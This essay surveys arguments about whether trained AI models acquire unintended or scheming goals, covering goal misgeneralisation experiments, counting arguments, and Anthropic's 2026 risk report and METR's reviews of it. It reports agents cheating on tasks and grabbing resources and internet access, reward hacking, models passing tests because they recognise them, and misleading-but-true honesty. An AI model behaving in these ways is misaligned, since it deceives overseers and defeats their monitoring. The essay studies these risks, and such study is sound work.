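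That possibility is less remote than it was when Pope wrote. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how swarms of agents at OpenAI coordinated during the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and obtain resources and internet access. The agents debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. This looks like a crude form of culture, and it happened outside the weights. It is much weaker evidence that training had given the agents alien aims, because a model that had only learned to finish tasks by any available route would also cheat and collect resources.

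### Breeding as a closer comparison

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder has a purpose, looks at each generation and changes the selection when something goes wrong. Most dogs are friendly to people because breeders and owners wanted them to be. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, made a related argument in 2022. He imagined breeding humans for friendliness, with the smartest of the currently friendly ones carefully running the process throughout. He thought it plausible that this would fail only once the humans being bred were far more capable than people are today.

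Selective breeding can also produce unexpected results. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade selected colonies of flour beetles for small populations. The beetles became more cannibalistic, which kept their populations small, though one might have expected them to lay fewer eggs instead. This is essentially reward hacking, since selection produced the desired number in a way that few people would have chosen. The beetles are a better guide to AI than the condom example because Wade measured a result and selected on it, as developers do. His case is less frightening than AI, because he could see what the beetles were doing and could have started selecting against it, whereas a developer who cannot tell friendliness from a good imitation would select for the imitation.

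Other critics question whether evolution failed at all. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points to the success of the human species, which now numbers more than eight billion. If intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the remains of earlier ones that died out for that reason, and we have found none. The essay concedes that this evidence is biased, because nobody would be here to discuss it if our own ancestors had died out for that reason.

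Still, a large population shows only how things have gone so far. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist asks why people who could move their minds to a better medium would keep DNA, a molecule nobody had heard of until recently. The optimist's best reply comes from machine learning rather than biology. Engineers routinely train networks for very specific tasks, which seems to flatly contradict the idea that outer selection cannot shape what a system does inside.

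That reply is right about ordinary tasks. It is weaker on motives, because a network can do its task for any of several reasons, and I don't expect the reasons to matter until the AI has options it lacked in training. Similarly, someone who watched early humans would have seen that what they wanted almost perfectly matched what helped them reproduce.

This makes the argument hard to refute with evidence from present models. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, the AI company Mechanize's reply to the book, makes that complaint in its title. The complaint is reasonable against anyone who treats the analogy as a forecast. The analogy with evolution is a reason to look for aims that merely accompanied the reward, but estimating the probability of finding them requires details of the particular training process.

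### The coin at the end of the level

For some years the standard laboratory example of such an aim came from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (first released in 2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards it for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in just a few per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

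The agent may have had no real goal, since a habit of running right would look the same. Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and when the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still found its way to the corner. A habit of moving in one direction would not have got it through the maze. Alexander Turner and colleagues later studied a similar mouse and found that it was more likely to take the cheese when its route passed close by. That mouse seems to have had several motives, including reaching the corner.

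CoinRun showed that a correct reward is not enough to teach the intended goal, because reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. It is weak evidence of how often language models will make this mistake. The CoinRun network started from random weights and saw only pixels, so nobody could tell it to aim for the coin, whereas a language model already has the concept of a coin and can read an instruction. Yet language models do make mistakes of this kind. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) gave the company's Gopher model examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown letters before working out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, it asked a pointless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. More recently, Tülu 3 denied that Franklin invented the lightning rod, a mistake that came from training rather than from examples in a prompt. None of these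 systems showed the behaviour that the evolution argument predicts, which is pursuing a large aim over a long period.

### Whether learning from human text gives a model human values

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope start from pretraining and reach the opposite conclusion. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they argue that human writing is so full of moral judgements that a model learns what people approve of before it becomes dangerous. They expect that even AIs that stopped obeying people would still protect them. Matthew Barnett argued more cautiously the same year that developers could use a model's judgement as the target for training, without first solving moral philosophy. His reason was that GPT-4 could already judge everyday moral questions about as well as most people, although earlier writers on AI risk had stressed how hard it would be to write down what humans value.

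Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they doubted whether a very intelligent AI would care about human values, but had never doubted that it would understand them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky added that predicting people is a different and harder task than being a person. A scientist writing a paper copies down the result of an experiment, but a model that predicts the paper has to work out the result. Cao and Vempala's documents about prime factors are likewise harder to predict than to write. Since the task is so different from being human, Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if a network solved it by thinking as humans do.

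He is right about how difficult the task is. But when he concludes that a different task produces a different kind of mind, he is again inferring the mechanism from the objective, and the objective doesn't settle whether the mind is different or similar. A network might predict a kind person's next sentence with machinery that has no kindness in it, as an actor can play a drunk while sober. When developers then train the network to answer as a kind person would, the smallest change may be to let that machinery control the network's own behaviour. Belrose and Pope's argument depends more on this later change than on anything about pretraining.

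The evidence for it is mixed. Post-trained models reuse many of the representations they have for human characters, and training on documents about well-behaved AI improves a model's choices. But Hunter and colleagues found human psychology a rather poor guide to spillover. A model can evidently learn each human trait from text without the traits occurring together as they do in a person.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, describes how later training might distort values that a model has learned from people. For example, developers might write "Always be honest" in their specification. A model can complete more tasks and please more raters if it interprets this as permitting statements that are true but misleading, so training favours that interpretation. The specification might also include an instruction to act in humanity's best interests,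 and the model might conclude that humanity would be better off if its developer slowed down. Thinking about this takes time away from its tasks, and developers who noticed would probably treat it as a bug, so training rewards the model for believing whatever is convenient. In both cases the model still has a human value largely in name.

Kokotajlo also considers what he calls if-else compromises, in which an AI pursues one goal in some contexts and a different one elsewhere. This would reconcile much of the evidence. A model might act on something like human decency in conversation, where most of its examples of decency came from, and pursue something like a score when it works alone on a coding task. Someone who had only talked to it would have no reason to suspect that it behaved differently on coding tasks.

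Present models give the human-text argument some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned. He compares what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection with what a median human would want, calls it a close choice, and says he would probably pick Claude. Yet Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on learned optimisers and now works at Anthropic, remains very worried about future systems. The two opinions are compatible. Pretraining on human text may explain why today's assistants are decent, but developers keep adding reinforcement learning, and how much of that decency will survive it is a separate question. Having values about as good as a human's is also a modest standard for a system with far more power than any human has had.

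### Counting goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) contains a careful version of the counting argument. An AI that does well in training because it wants what the developers want, or because it wants reward, needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer does well in training to gain influence, which is useful for almost any long-term goal. There therefore seem to be many more goals that would lead to scheming. Carlsmith relied on what he called a hazy version of the argument, which does not assume that training picks goals at random. In this version, the number of goals that could lead to scheming is a reason to take it seriously unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for AIs that pursue goals, understand their situation and are trained with roughly the methods of 2023.

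Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can never generalise, when in fact they routinely do. A task that takes ten yes-or-no values and returns a yes-or-no answer has 1,024 possible inputs. If a network trains on 900 of them, 2¹²⁴ functions fit the training data perfectly, one for every way of answering the other 124. Fewer than one in a billion trillion of these functions get at least 90% of the unseen answers right, so someone who counted functions would expect the network to fail on unseen inputs.

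Hubinger answered that one should instead count settings of the weights, since gradient descent searches through these. Far more settings produce a simple function than any particular complicated one, so on this view a counting argument explains why networks generalise. The argument still relies on counting, but the number of possible goals no longer determines its conclusion.

A standard way to make simplicity exact shows why. Let the probability of a motive halve with each extra bit needed to describe it. Describing a schemer takes S bits for the general strategy of gaining influence to pursue a goal, plus |g| bits for the goal g. The weights of all possible schemers add up to

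Σ 2^−(S + |g|) = 2^−S × Σ 2^−|g| ≤ 2^−S.

The last step holds for any code in which no complete description is the beginning of another, because the weights 2^−|g| then sum to at most 1, however many goals there are. If the intended motive takes L bits, the odds of scheming over that motive are at most 2^(L−S) to 1. For S = 30, the odds could be as high as 1,024 to 1 in favour of scheming if L = 40, but are at least 1,024 to 1 against it if L = 20.

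Nobody knows S or L for a real network. "Pursue what the developers want" is short in English, and a network that already has the concept from pretraining might need few extra bits to store it as a goal, but the same is true of "gain influence". Carlsmith himself gave simplicity little weight, because he thought the few bits saved by a simpler goal are tiny compared with the capacity of a large network. Even with good estimates, the argument would need another bridge principle, that gradient descent finds solutions about as often as this formula implies. Wang and Murfet relied on a similar principle for their small bracket networks, and treated it as a hypothesis.

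Kokotajlo's forecast shows what remains of the argument without counting possible goals. Most possible goals fall into his "other" category, which covers goals the developers didn't write down, intend or reward. Yet for most particular goals in that category, it is hard to explain plausibly how an AI would come to have them. The category still deserves some probability because many unlikely goals can add up, but we can't infer how much from the category's size.

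### What supports a judgement that risk is low

A company that deploys a powerful model has to reach a conclusion before these disputes are settled. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this argument the most formal part of the 186-page report. The argument combines three kinds of evidence, which would fail in different circumstances.

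| Kind of evidence | What Anthropic claims | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. | A more capable successor, or a model that hides what it can do |
| Alignment | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. | Models that recognise tests and behave better in them |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and other measures are likely to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts. | Misconduct that the monitors miss |

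The second claim rests partly on an argument from training to behaviour. Anthropic considers it "somewhat unlikely" that the processes used to train these models produced hidden, pervasive misalignment. It draws stronger conclusions from its experience with earlier models and its tests of the finished ones. It seems right to put less weight on the argument from training, because many different motives fit the same training.

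METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

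METR's confidence in the alignment evidence had been limited for some time. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, citing experience with earlier models and the two models' limited capability. When METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it doubted the alignment tests because the model might know when it was being tested.

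Some invented numbers show how much that doubt matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned before anyone tests it, and that an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model passes one time in ten, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 1%. If it usually recognises the test and passes nine times in ten, a pass lowers the probability only to about 9%. The value of a pass therefore depends almost entirely on how often a misaligned model would pass, which can't be learned from the result itself.

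Anthropic and the reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but their reasons lead to different expectations about the next model. Good alignment training might carry over to a successor, at least if it is trained similarly, but limited capability will not, because developers are trying to remove the limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.
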